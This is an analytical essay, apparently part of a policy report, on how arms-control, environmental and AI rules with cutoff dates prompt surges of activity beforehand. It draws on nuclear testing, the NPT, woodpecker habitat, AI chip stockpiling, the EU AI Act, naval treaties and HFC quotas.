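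The drafters offered non-nuclear members compensation. The United States then hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, and Article V promised these members the benefits of such explosions as cheaply as possible. Timerbaev reports that no country ever officially asked for one. The compensation that mattered was the five nuclear states' promise to work towards giving up their own weapons.

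### The promise in Article VI

The treaty can be read as a phased agreement. In the first phase, no more countries acquire nuclear weapons, and in the second, the countries that have them give them up. But the second phase has no trigger. Article VI obliges every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general disarmament. It doesn't specify a year, a number of warheads or an event that would start the second phase.

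Other governments had asked for a stronger commitment to disarmament. The early American and Soviet drafts, and the joint draft of August 1967, mentioned disarmament only in the nonbinding preamble. In September 1967 Mexico proposed an article requiring states with nuclear weapons to negotiate with all speed towards specific goals, including the destruction of their stockpiles. The superpowers based their article on Mexico's but deleted the list of goals, arguing that discussing concrete measures might wreck the treaty. They also extended the duty to negotiate to all parties, including those without nuclear weapons. Sweden persuaded them to add the phrase "at an early date".

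Romania proposed requiring the nuclear powers to adopt concrete measures within five years to reduce and eventually eliminate their arsenals. This would have made a date the trigger for the second phase. The Soviet Union rejected the idea at a Warsaw Pact meeting in Sofia in March 1968, saying that it would destroy cooperation on the treaty. In late May a Soviet diplomat asked whether the Americans would accept stronger wording about eliminating all nuclear weapons, but they objected and he did not pursue it.

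In 1965 Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, proposed that non-nuclear states renounce the bomb only for a fixed time, and be released from that promise if the nuclear powers made no progress on disarmament during it. West Germany strongly supported the plan. The non-aligned countries disliked it because it put duties only on states without weapons, and by 1967 an American negotiator saw it as a rival to the NPT. The plan would have made the privileged status of the five nuclear powers depend on their progress on disarmament. But because everyone would have known when the promises ended, it might also have left a dozen countries preparing to build bombs as the deadline approached.

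A weaker form of this pressure remained. The NPT's initial term was 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. In 1995, many non-nuclear states feared that a permanent extension would let the five keep their arsenals forever. They accepted the extension in return for regular reviews and principles that included completing a ban on nuclear tests and negotiating an end to the production of nuclear material for weapons. The test ban treaty opened for signature the next year but has never entered into force, because the United States and China, among others, have not ratified it.

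Article VI has had some legal and diplomatic successes. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must conclude disarmament negotiations, not just hold them, and in 2000 the five nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. Washington and Moscow have also cut their arsenals. A 1987 treaty eliminated a whole category of missiles, and New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It is hard to say how much Article VI contributed to these cuts, since both governments also wanted to save money and reduce the danger of war.

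Much of that progress has since been reversed. The United States left the missile treaty in 2019, and New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. The think tank BASIC warns that losing these agreements could further weaken confidence in the NPT's review process. NTI's *Three Strikes* (2026) notes that China is rapidly expanding its arsenal.

The review conference of April and May 2026 ended without an agreed document, as those of 2015 and 2022 had. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the final obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never have nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence and Iran refused to accept it. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that such conferences should not focus on regional disputes. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on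 nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) finds that the problem is wider, since several countries are ready to obstruct agreement and the five nuclear-weapon states are divided among themselves.

Both can be right, but a deal on Iran would have done little for Article VI. Flatoff and Kimball describe how the five nuclear-weapon states, who disagreed about almost everything else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The last version called only for "constructive dialogue" that might help later talks. When the United States proposed arms control talks among several nuclear powers, China replied that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its responsibilities onto others. The next review conference is due in 2031, more than 60 years after Romania's five years would have started.

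### The states left outside

India's position hardened once it was clear that the treaty would recognise China, but not India, as a nuclear-weapon state. In December 1967 the Canadian High Commissioner warned Prime Minister Indira Gandhi that Canada might review its aid if India refused to sign. She replied that, with China and Pakistan as neighbours, she saw no alternative to keeping the nuclear option open.

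In public, India objected that the treaty did nothing to stop the nuclear powers from building more weapons. Internal papers from April 1968, which IDSA examined, are less idealistic. M.A. Husain, India's negotiator, wrote that disarmament measures would be hard to justify in a treaty that dealt only with the spread of weapons, but that India should keep arguing for them to explain its refusal. A committee of senior officials advised voting for any stronger disarmament clause and then saying that it did not go far enough. IDSA counts the missed cutoff among India's real concerns, along with China's freedom to enlarge its arsenal. Like the third developer in the opening case, India could not qualify in time and so had little reason to sign.

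India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, calling the test peaceful, and tested again in 1998. Because India stayed outside the treaty, other countries cut off nuclear trade with it for decades, which slowed its nuclear power programme. But in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, agreed to let its members trade with India anyway. Weiss stresses that this did not make India a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. Outlook India's *Inbuilt Bias* explains that full recognition would require amending the 1967 date.

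The trade exemption left the cutoff in place but reduced the penalty for missing it. A country that refuses to join may now hope that others will restore much of what it lost if it is important enough and waits long enough. That hope could encourage countries to hold out, although only India has received such an exemption and smaller states have little reason to expect the same treatment.

Pakistan told diplomats in 1968 that it would not sign the treaty unless India did, and it tested its own bomb in 1998. Israel has never signed. Argentina and Chile similarly refused to sign without Brazil, but all three joined in the 1990s.

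South Africa shows how the clause applies to a latecomer. It secretly built six nuclear devices, dismantled them, and joined the treaty in July 1991 as a non-nuclear state, apparently mainly because apartheid was nearing its end. It disclosed the weapons two years later. Having built them did not entitle it to join as a nuclear-weapon state, since it had not exploded one before 1967. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had nuclear weapons on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up, also joined as non-nuclear states. Without the cutoff, each of these governments would have had something to gain by testing a bomb before negotiating.

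### Discrimination and the number of nuclear states

The charge that the treaty discriminates is accurate as a description, even though Indian officials may have used it partly as a cover. Two countries with identical weapons have different rights if only one of them tested before the cutoff. Critics of AI limits fear a similar division between today's leading developers and everyone else.

Defenders reply that the treaty kept the number of nuclear states low. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and American intelligence later warned that as many as 15 countries had reasons to want them. Since the treaty opened for signature, only Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have joined the original five, and South Africa has given up its weapons, leaving nine nuclear states today.

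A forecast that did not come true is weak evidence for any particular cause. The National Security Archive cites two Norwegian analysts, Maerli and Lodgaard, who believe that many more countries would have nuclear weapons without the treaty and its inspections. It also cites Etel Solingen, who credits the treaty with some successes but thinks that leaders' concern for their political survival at home may have mattered more. American pressure stopped a secret programme in Taiwan, and many countries that could have built a bomb were American allies, so they had less need for one. The treaty probably helped by giving such governments a respectable way to say no and by assuring them that their neighbours were under inspection, but no one knows how many bombs that prevented.

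Even if far more states would have acquired nuclear weapons without the treaty, that justifies barring new nuclear-weapon states, but not letting the existing ones keep their status for ever. The drafters could have combined the 1967 cutoff with Romania's five-year deadline, or with a privilege that lapsed unless the five disarmed. But the Soviet Union and the United States refused even a list of disarmament measures, so a stricter treaty might have had no nuclear-weapon states in it. The non-nuclear states also had some bargaining power, because a treaty that West Germany, Italy and Japan refused to sign would have been of little use to either superpower. They used it to win inspections they could accept, a right to nuclear technology and a 25-year limit on the treaty's duration, which they gave up in 1995.

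## Surges of activity before a ban or limit takes effect

The five nuclear-weapon states had already qualified under the 1967 cutoff, so further tests could not improve their status. Several still tested heavily just before agreements that restricted testing, because a test shows designers whether a warhead works, and they can keep using that knowledge after testing becomes illegal.

In a last-minute surge, each extra test, tree or chip is worth something by itself, so the surge doesn't end when a party reaches a threshold, as a rush to qualify does. The party may end up with a stock that outlasts the ban, such as test data or chips. Or it may only want to act while the activity is still legal, like a landowner who drains a marsh to build on it.

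A burst of activity before a deadline doesn't prove that the deadline caused it. The activity may have been growing for years, or the party may have planned it before anyone proposed a limit. The earlier trend and what the parties said they were doing can help separate these explanations. The best evidence is a comparison with similar parties that the limit would not have affected, but no such comparison is possible for nuclear testing because so few countries had bombs to test.

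### The 1958 moratorium

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and asked the other nuclear powers to do the same. It had finished its largest test series to date only days earlier. On 22 August President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend tests for a year once talks on a ban began. The American moratorium started on 31 October, which gave the weapons laboratories ten weeks' notice.

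Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* gives these yearly counts:

| | 1955 | 1956 | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 18 | 32 | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| Soviet Union | 6 | 9 | 16 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Britain | 0 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The dates of the 1958 tests show the surge more clearly than the totals do. *Operation HARDTACK II Nuclear Events, 1958* lists thirteen American shots in Nevada between 16 and 30 October, including three on the 22nd, three on the 29th and two on the 30th. That is about a sixth of the year's American tests in fifteen days. Most of the thirteen were small, and one produced no measurable explosion.

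The Soviet Union did not keep to its own halt in nuclear testing. *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005) dates every atmospheric test at the Arctic site where the Soviet Union exploded its largest bombs. It lists none between 21 March and 30 September 1958, then nineteen in 26 days, including two that failed. Those nineteen tests were more than half of the Soviet total for the year.

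Most of the American tests in the Pacific that year cannot have been a response to Eisenhower's announcement, because the 35-shot series there ran from April to August. Its planners may have expected a ban eventually, since governments had already discussed one in London, but they had no date. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* attributes the record year partly to the approaching moratorium and partly to an arms race that was speeding up anyway. It says the moratorium led the laboratories to send as many types of device as they could to the test range.

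The earlier trend gives a rough estimate of how many American tests in 1958 were due to the deadline. The number of tests rose from 18 in 1956 to 32 in 1957. If it had grown at the same rate again, there would have been about 57 tests in 1958 instead of 77, so the deadline would account for about 20. If it had stayed at 32, the deadline would account for 45. The Soviet case is harder to judge because autumn was a normal testing season at Novaya Zemlya, where both of the atmospheric tests in 1957 also took place in September and October. But nineteen tests in under four weeks is far more than the season alone would suggest.

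Even if the deadline caused the whole increase, the moratorium reduced testing while it lasted. The United States averaged 26 tests a year over 1958, 1959 and 1960, fewer than in 1957. The Soviet Union averaged 11, down from 16 in 1957. A surge before a permanent ban would have mattered even less to the long-run total, although the weapons it helped develop would have remained.

The moratorium was temporary, and it did not stop preparations for more tests. Khalturin and colleagues report that the Soviet Union used the pause to build a large experimental area at Novaya Zemlya for bombs of around 100 megatons. It resumed testing in September 1961, and at the end of October it exploded the most powerful bomb in history there, a bomb of about 58 megatons. Test counts for 1959 and 1960 omit this preparation, so they make the pause look more complete than it was.

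### Hurrying by neglecting something else

The next surge came before the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The Soviet Union carried out 79 tests in 1962 and the United States 96, both far above the figures for 1957.

At Novaya Zemlya, workers began digging tunnels for underground tests in 1960. Khalturin and colleagues report that because talks on the treaty were under way, the Soviets stopped this work and put almost all of the site's resources into finishing their atmospheric programme, which the treaty would ban. Underground tests would remain legal, and workers resumed digging in August 1963, just before the signing. Someone who looked only at the total budget or staff numbers could have missed this surge.

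The timing is odd for a last-minute rush, though. The Soviets exploded eleven bombs at the site between 18 and 25 December 1962 and none anywhere in 1963, so they had finished seven months before the treaty. They may have expected an agreement sooner, or simply completed the programme. The arms race could also explain the high number of tests in 1962, because the moratorium had just collapsed and both sides had three years of untested designs.

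### Twenty-one months to prepare for a 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty gives the clearest documentary evidence that officials planned a surge. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it on 3 July 1974. It limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but only from 31 March 1976.

General Ernest Graves, who was then helping to run the American nuclear weapons programme, was partly responsible for the delay. In a published interview, *Lieutenant General Ernest Graves* (1997), he recalls insisting on eighteen months before the limit took effect so that the laboratories could complete programmes that needed larger explosions. The government approved an accelerated series of high-yield tests and provided extra money for it. The laboratories struggled to finish, but Graves considered the programme a success overall.

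Graves also explains why the tests were so valuable. If designers could halve a warhead's weight without reducing its yield, the military could build a smaller and cheaper missile to carry it. The savings would last as long as the missile was in service, so a few explosions before the deadline could pay off for decades.

The treaty limited the size of tests, and US laboratories ran a series of high-yield tests in March 1976, the last month in which it allowed them. This programme does not show up in the yearly counts because it changed the size of tests and did not increase their number. The United States carried out 24 tests in 1973, 22 in 1974, 22 in 1975 and 20 in 1976.

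For the Soviet side, Khalturin and colleagues give the total underground yield at Novaya Zemlya each year:

| Year | Underground tests | Total yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1 | 2,450 |
| 1972 | 2 | 1,130 |
| 1973 | 3 | 7,820 |
| 1974 | 2 | 3,430 |
| 1975 | 4 | 4,190 |
| 1976 | 2 | 140 |
| 1977 | 2 | 130 |

All six tests of 1974 and 1975 came after the signing. Their combined yield of 7.6 megatons looks like a surge compared with the figures for 1976 and 1977, but less so compared with 1973, when the Soviet total peaked before there was a treaty to sign. Two enormous explosions that autumn account for nearly all of the 1973 total. The Soviet Union was already testing very large weapons underground, and it probably continued with much of what it had planned until the limit took effect.

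The Soviets usually tested at Novaya Zemlya between August and November, before ice closed the shipping routes. The limit took effect almost 21 months after the signing, so they had two full seasons before it applied. With a six-month gap, they would have had one.

The military wanted the long gap so that it could test, but negotiators also needed the time to close a loophole. Both countries used nuclear explosions for civil engineering, or hoped to, and a government could have disguised a large weapons test as one of these. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, says he cannot imagine failing to reach agreement in a year and a half. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, replies that the treaty cannot operate until they have closed the loophole, and Gromyko answers that there are no grounds for such fears. The treaty's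 dates alone don't show whether the negotiators or the weapons laboratories needed the delay more.

The weapons programme could also reduce its losses by getting a higher limit, which would leave fewer tests that had to happen before the deadline. Graves remembers an original proposal of 50 kilotons, which rose to 150 after the laboratories objected. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76*, quotes a diary entry with a different account, from a former deputy of Kissinger's at an embassy reception in 1984. He said that the American military asked for 600 kilotons, Kissinger thought that too high, and the two sides agreed on 200 before settling on 150. Both accounts are recollections from years later, and they may describe different stages of the same argument.

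The limit worked when it took effect, even though it had no legal force. According to the White House's *Notice to the Press* (1976), the government would not submit the treaty to the Senate until there was an agreement on peaceful explosions. The treaty was not ratified until 1990, but both countries agreed to respect the 150-kiloton limit from the planned date. The average yield of underground tests at Novaya Zemlya fell from about 1.2 megatons before that date to about 100 kilotons afterwards.

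### France and China before the comprehensive ban

Talks on a treaty to ban all nuclear tests began in 1994, and the treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. France had stopped testing in April 1992, and *Nuclear Arms Control and Non-Proliferation* records that it kept to its moratorium until September 1995. It then carried out five tests before the end of the year and a sixth on 27 January 1996. France had carried out six tests in each of 1990 and 1991, so it fitted a normal year's testing into about five months.

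The deadline set by the coming test ban is the most plausible explanation for France's last six nuclear tests. France had not tested for more than three years when President Jacques Chirac announced in June 1995 that it would carry out a final series of up to eight tests and then sign the test ban treaty. Without the ban, France might still have resumed testing at some point, but it would not have needed to fit the whole series into one winter.

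China also tested nuclear weapons in 1995 and 1996, but at about the same pace as before. The Arms Control Association counts two Chinese tests a year from 1992 to 1996, except in 1993, when there was one. The last took place on 29 July 1996, eight weeks before the treaty opened for signature. China may have chosen more ambitious tests because of the deadline, which yearly counts would not show.

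### Landowners and the red-cockaded woodpecker

There are too few nuclear powers to tell what each would have done without a deadline. Forest owners in North Carolina provide a better test, because there are many of them and a strict environmental rule threatened some much more than others.

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 makes it illegal to harm an endangered animal, and American courts have accepted that damaging its habitat can count as harm. The red-cockaded woodpecker lives in old pine forests in the southern United States. It prefers to nest in pines more than 70 years old but will use trees of 40 to 70 years if it has to, and it looks for food in stands as young as 30 years. Under guidelines from 1985, a landowner with a colony had to protect between 60 and 300 acres for it. Leaving 200 acres of mature pine uncut could cost the landowner $30,000 to $200,000 in timber sales.

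An owner could legally cut down a whole forest only until a colony of woodpeckers moved in. The trigger was an event instead of a date, but owners could judge how likely it was from the number of colonies nearby, since the birds may fly up to 15 miles to find a new home. They could also prevent it by removing the old trees. An AI incident that nobody can foresee is different, but an event trigger can cause a surge if people can see the event approaching.

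Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, first worked out when cutting early should pay. An owner does it if

chance that woodpeckers settle × chance that officials find them × income lost to the restrictions > cost of cutting early.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that woodpeckers will settle on a landowner's property and officials will find them. Timber worth $100,000 would then be off limits, and the owner could earn only $10,000 from the land in other ways, such as selling pine needles for garden mulch. The expected loss is 20 percent of $90,000, or $18,000. If cutting the trees a few years early would lose less than $18,000 of growth, the owner would do better financially to cut now. This condition has the same form as the earlier one for a developer deciding whether to rush.

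Cutting early often cost landowners little. For an owner who cares only about timber, southern pine is best cut at 30 to 35 years, and the exact year makes little difference. Owners who kept older trees mostly wanted a pleasant wood or good hunting. They could earn more from timber by cutting sooner, so the threat of regulation gave them a further reason to cut.

To find out whether owners behaved this way, Lueck and Michael used a US Forest Service survey of randomly chosen forest plots. They kept 1,199 private plots in the eastern part of the state, all with pine or mixed forest that might attract woodpeckers. The Forest Service had visited each plot in 1984 or 1985 and again in 1989 or 1990. Owners had cut 385 of the plots, or 32 percent, when the trees were on average about 48 years old. For each plot, Lueck and Michael counted the known woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles.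 They then compared plots that had many colonies nearby with plots that had few, adjusting for the age and species of the trees, the quality of the site, the value of the timber and the type of owner.

Plots closer to woodpeckers were more likely to lose their trees. The table gives the estimated chance that an owner cut a stand during the study period, using colonies within 15 miles:

| Age of trees | No colonies | 7 colonies | 171 colonies |
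|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 27.8% | 28.0% | 33.8% |
| 50 years | 44.1% | 44.3% | 50.9% |
| 70 years | 61.5% | 61.7% | 67.8% |

The average was seven colonies in the coastal counties, where the birds were scarcest, and 171 in the five counties of the Sandhills, where they were most common. Many colonies raised the chance of cutting by six or seven percentage points, while a few made almost no difference.

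Owners also cut younger trees when more colonies were nearby, with the age at cutting an estimated 3.3 years lower for 171 colonies within 15 miles than for 7. Lueck and Michael think it more likely that a small number of owners changed their plans a lot than that every owner cut three years sooner. The average would fall by three years if one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70. One landowner, Ben Cone, became well known for cutting his trees at 40 years instead of 80 after woodpeckers settled on part of his land.

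The study also estimates that owners in the southern coastal plain cut between about 5,100 and 15,100 extra acres of pine to avoid regulation, at most 1.6 percent of the 961,000 acres there that were old enough for the birds. But much of the lost land was in the Sandhills, where it could have supported up to 67 colonies under ideal conditions. Private land there had only 84 colonies in the early 1980s. A surge that is small relative to the whole activity can still do a lot of damage if it happens in the places the rule is meant to protect.

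The statistical evidence is good but not overwhelming. The effect was significant when Lueck and Michael counted colonies within 10 or 15 miles, but not within 5. They suspect that some plots very close to woodpeckers were already under restrictions, so their owners could not cut. They also used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction, and several results would narrowly miss the usual standard in a two-sided test. Because woodpecker colonies were densest in the Sandhills, anything else that made owners there cut sooner, such as a new sawmill, could account for part of the difference.

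Other research makes coincidence a less likely explanation. Zhang (2004), in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, independently studied the same woodpecker and found that owners near its known or suspected habitat were more likely to cut, and to clear the whole stand when they did. In a later paper, Lueck and Michael (2004) found the effect again in data from the 1980s but little sign of it in the 1990s.

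This change fits the theory, because the rules had become less threatening to landowners in between. In 1992 officials drafted guidelines that roughly halved the old forest an owner had to protect for each colony. In 1995 they introduced the Safe Harbor programme, in which owners promise to look after the woodpeckers they already have and face no further restrictions if more arrive. Owners then had less to gain from cutting early, and they apparently did less of it. The evidence only compares two decades, though, and timber markets may also have changed.

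The later paper also looked at national forests in the Pacific Northwest, where the government owns the trees. The same law led to less cutting there, as its supporters intended. Public forest managers do not lose their own money when a protected species moves in, so they have much less reason to get rid of its habitat first.

### Two faster surges on the same coast

In the woodpecker study, people responded slowly to a risk that lasted for years. North Carolina also had a surge in the spring of 1999, when state regulators proposed tighter controls on draining wetlands and landowners began digging ditches while they still could. According to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite, landowners developed 15 to 20 times as much wetland in a few months as they normally would in a year. There is no comparison group, but ordinary growth cannot explain a jump of that size.

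Something similar happened in the town of Boiling Spring Lakes after officials identified groups of woodpeckers there. *More on ESA-Induced Habitat Loss*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, notes that the town issued 368 permits for cutting timber in under a year, largely because owners feared federal rules. Felling a tree doesn't require building a test site or training a team. When an activity is easy and many people can do it, even a short warning is enough to allow a surge, whereas the American weapons laboratories struggled to finish their programme in almost two years.

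### Stockpiling AI chips

A surge before an AI limit would probably start with purchases. Developers can order chips or collect data within weeks, but they need months to train a large model and years to build a data centre.

American controls on exporting AI chips to China gave buyers a reason to stock up. After the first controls, in October 2022, Nvidia designed the A800, a slower chip for China that complied with them. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year, for $1 billion, and another $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips for 2024. The buyers worried that the US government would tighten the rules. It did so that October, and Nvidia then needed a licence to sell the A800 to China.

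The order for 2024 was worth four times as much as the order for 2023, so most of the planned stock had not arrived when the rules changed. An order protects a buyer only if the seller can deliver before the deadline. Like the weapons laboratories, the Chinese companies could move only so fast, in their case because of the supplier.

Fear of new controls was only one reason to buy. ChatGPT had come out nine months earlier, and technology companies everywhere wanted more chips than Nvidia could make. American firms, which faced no export controls, were placing huge orders too. To measure the effect of the controls, one would have to know how much faster Chinese orders grew than those of comparable buyers elsewhere, which cannot be worked out from the headline figure of $5 billion.

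Unlike data from a nuclear test, a chip stockpile also loses value as rivals acquire more chips. In Gan's model of AI labs, a lab's supply of chips doubles every six months. At that rate, if a company bought as many chips today as its rival owns, the stockpile would equal only a quarter of the rival's supply a year later. Stockpiling therefore helps most if the ban is short or also slows everyone else.

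### The European Union's transitional clauses

The EU's AI Act contains an exemption that could affect when developers release their models. Under Article 111, as adopted in 2024, companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to meet the Act's requirements for such models. These requirements include documenting how the company trained the model and, for the most powerful models, testing for serious risks. Companies that released a model on or after 2 August 2025 had to comply from the start.

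This grandfathering expires, and the reward for a quick release is small (G is low in the earlier formula). Leading companies replace their models every few months, so a model from July 2025 will be out of date well before its exemption ends, and its successors get no exemption.

The second exemption could be worth more. Under the 2024 text, the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, do not apply to a system on the market before 2 August 2026 unless its developer significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but for most private users the exemption has no end date. A company with a stable product could therefore rush to release it and then avoid redesigning it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. A postponement removes the immediate pressure to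 hurry, but if the cutoff moves with the rules, companies also get longer to put exempt products on the market.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cutoff for general-purpose models, was a prominent exception to the first incentive. If the two extra years had mattered much to the company, it would have had a strong reason to launch a week earlier. A single release proves little, since OpenAI may have been unable to finish sooner or may have expected to meet the requirements anyway.

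### Has a frontier developer sped up because of a coming limit?

None of these cases shows that an AI developer has sped up training to beat a limit. The Chinese chip orders come closest, but they show companies buying hardware before an export rule, which they can do without training models any faster. The date of GPT-5 is weak evidence against such a rush. This is far too little to conclude that developers don't respond to deadlines, especially as they keep their training schedules secret and the limits so far have been mild. A rush can also be hard to detect. Graves's programme did not show up in the yearly test counts, and historians can identify it because a general later described what he had asked for and why.

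Release dates alone could easily be misleading, because companies already launch models in quick succession to keep up with each other, and almost any deadline will have a few launches shortly before it. Stronger evidence would be an internal plan showing that a company scheduled a training run earlier because of the coming rule. Without such a plan, researchers could use the woodpecker method and compare models that a rule would cover with similar models that it would not. If only the covered models appeared sooner than planned, competition between companies would be a less convincing explanation.

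## Allowances based on what a party already has

A developer that brings a training run forward to beat a ban gains one model. If an agreement instead sets future allowances as a share of what each party already has, anything a party adds beforehand increases its allowance for as long as the agreement lasts.

Suppose A and B each have 100 missiles, and a coming treaty will require each to destroy half of the missiles it has on a set date. If neither builds more, both keep 50. If A first doubles its stock to 200, it keeps 100. A has destroyed 100 missiles, which looks like a large concession, but A still has as many as it started with, while B has lost half.

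The treaty could instead fix the total at 100 missiles and divide it in proportion to existing stocks. The table compares the two rules.

| | Each keeps half its stock | They share a fixed total of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds more | A: 50, B: 50 | A: 50, B: 50 |
| Only A doubles its stock | A: 100, B: 50 | A: 67, B: 33 |
| Both double their stocks | A: 100, B: 100 | A: 50, B: 50 |

Under the first rule, A and B can cancel the whole cut by building. Under the second, the total stays at 100, but A can increase its share by building, so B has to build as well to keep its half. Both then pay for 100 missiles that don't change the result.

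Averaging over several years makes the baseline harder to inflate. If the baseline is a three-year average and A has 200 missiles in only one of those years, its baseline is 133 and it keeps 67.

### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned large new fleets. When a naval conference opened in Washington on 12 November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the other delegations by proposing that all three countries stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at once. They would scrap those under construction, along with many older ones, and keep fleets roughly in proportion to their existing strength.

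The Americans counted unfinished ships in that strength. According to a newspaper report from that month, held by the National Library of New Zealand, a ship 50 percent complete counted as half a ship of its size. By this measure, Japan's fleet was closer to 50 than to 60 percent of the American or British one. Japan wanted 70 percent and settled for 60, in return for limits on new fortifications in the western Pacific. EBSCO gives the final tonnage caps as 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The bargaining therefore started from the existing fleets, but they did not completely determine the result.

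According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan accepted less than equality because the head of its delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that mutual limits would also shrink the American fleet and make it less of a threat. The United States could have outbuilt Japan in an open race.

The hardest dispute was over the new Japanese battleship Mutsu. Hughes had listed it as unfinished, so Japan would have had to scrap it. Japan insisted that the ship was complete, having commissioned it on 24 October, less than three weeks before the conference opened. Katō also pleaded for it because of strong feeling in Japan, where schoolchildren had helped to pay for it.

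The date suggests that Japan may have rushed to finish the Mutsu, since governments had known since the summer that a conference was coming. But fitting out the ship took about 17 months after its launch in May 1920, compared with about a year for its sister ship, the Nagato, so any rush at the end may only have made up for earlier delays.

The three governments settled the matter in mid-December. Britain agreed to let Japan keep the Mutsu only if the ratio stayed the same and Japan scrapped older tonnage in exchange, according to a report in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers. Keeping the Mutsu gave Japan two ships of the latest design, and a British minister told Parliament in May 1922 that this upset the balance of the American scheme (Hansard, 1922). The United States therefore insisted on finishing two more modern battleships as compensation, and Britain concluded that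 it had to build two new ones to keep up.

The treaty text published by San Diego State University lists what each country gave up in exchange. When the United States finished its two ships, it had to dispose of the North Dakota and the Delaware. Britain could build two ships of up to 35,000 tons each, and would then dispose of four older battleships. According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, Japan's determination to keep the Mutsu resulted in five battleships beyond Hughes's opening proposal. Total tonnage stayed under control, but the navies replaced old ships with better ones.

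The United States still gave up a great deal. It stopped work on the battleship Washington in February 1922, when the ship was nearly 76 percent complete, and sank it as a gunnery target in November 1924, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington (BB-47), construction canceled 1922*. However, the treaty allowed navies to convert a few unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, notes that the United States converted the Lexington and Saratoga, and Japan the Akagi and Kaga. A navy that had started more ships than it could keep therefore recovered part of what it had spent on them.

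Competition then moved to smaller ships. The treaty defined a capital ship as one of more than 10,000 tons, or with guns larger than eight inches, and it did not limit how many smaller warships a navy could build. Britain already had cruisers of almost 10,000 tons and wanted to keep them, so the tonnage threshold also partly reflected an existing fleet. All three navies soon started building cruisers up to the limit, such as the American Pensacola. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to restrain this construction. In 1930 the London Naval Treaty limited heavy cruisers to 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan.

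Cruisers were already getting larger before the treaty, but the treaty made 10,000 tons the obvious size to build. A slightly larger ship would have counted against a navy's battleship tonnage, and a much smaller one would have been at a disadvantage against foreign cruisers.

### Refrigerants and the Kigali Amendment

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are gases used mainly in refrigerators and air conditioners. They replaced chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016, governments meeting in Kigali amended the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, to require cuts in HFCs. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex F* gives the formulas for each country's limits, which are percentages of a baseline. The baseline is the country's average HFC use and production in three reference years, plus part of its earlier baseline for HCFCs, the older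 gases that HFCs were replacing.

| Group | Reference years | Share of HCFC baseline added | Freeze | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–2013 | 15% | none | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–2022 | 65% | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| Ten developing countries with hot climates, including India | 2024–2026 | 65% | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

The developed countries' reference years had already passed when governments adopted the amendment, so companies there could not inflate the baseline. But developing countries were using few HFCs then and wanted room to grow, so they got later reference years. This gave Chinese producers more than three years' notice and Indian producers more than seven.

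China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020) describes Chinese producers speeding up construction before their reference years started, so that they could run new plants throughout those years and compete for larger quotas. In 2019 they added capacity for 80,000 tonnes a year of R32, a common refrigerant for home air conditioners, and 90,000 tonnes of two other HFCs.

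They then sold much of the gas at a loss. According to Huanqiu's *配额之争尘埃落定 氟化工产业格局有望重塑*, which is based on interviews with the companies, HFC sales at Juhua, the largest producer of R32, rose by 45.67 percent in 2020 while its HFC prices fell by 31.91 percent. The whole company's profit dropped from 899 million yuan to 95 million. Around the end of 2022, R32 sold for 12,000 to 14,000 yuan a tonne and cost about 18,000 to make.

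These losses could be a sensible investment. Suppose a company loses 5,000 yuan on one extra tonne sold in each of the three reference years. It has then spent 15,000 yuan to raise its average by one tonne a year. If quotas later make the gas scarce enough to earn 5,000 yuan a tonne, the company recovers its money in three years. After that, it can keep selling the extra tonne each year, less any later cuts.

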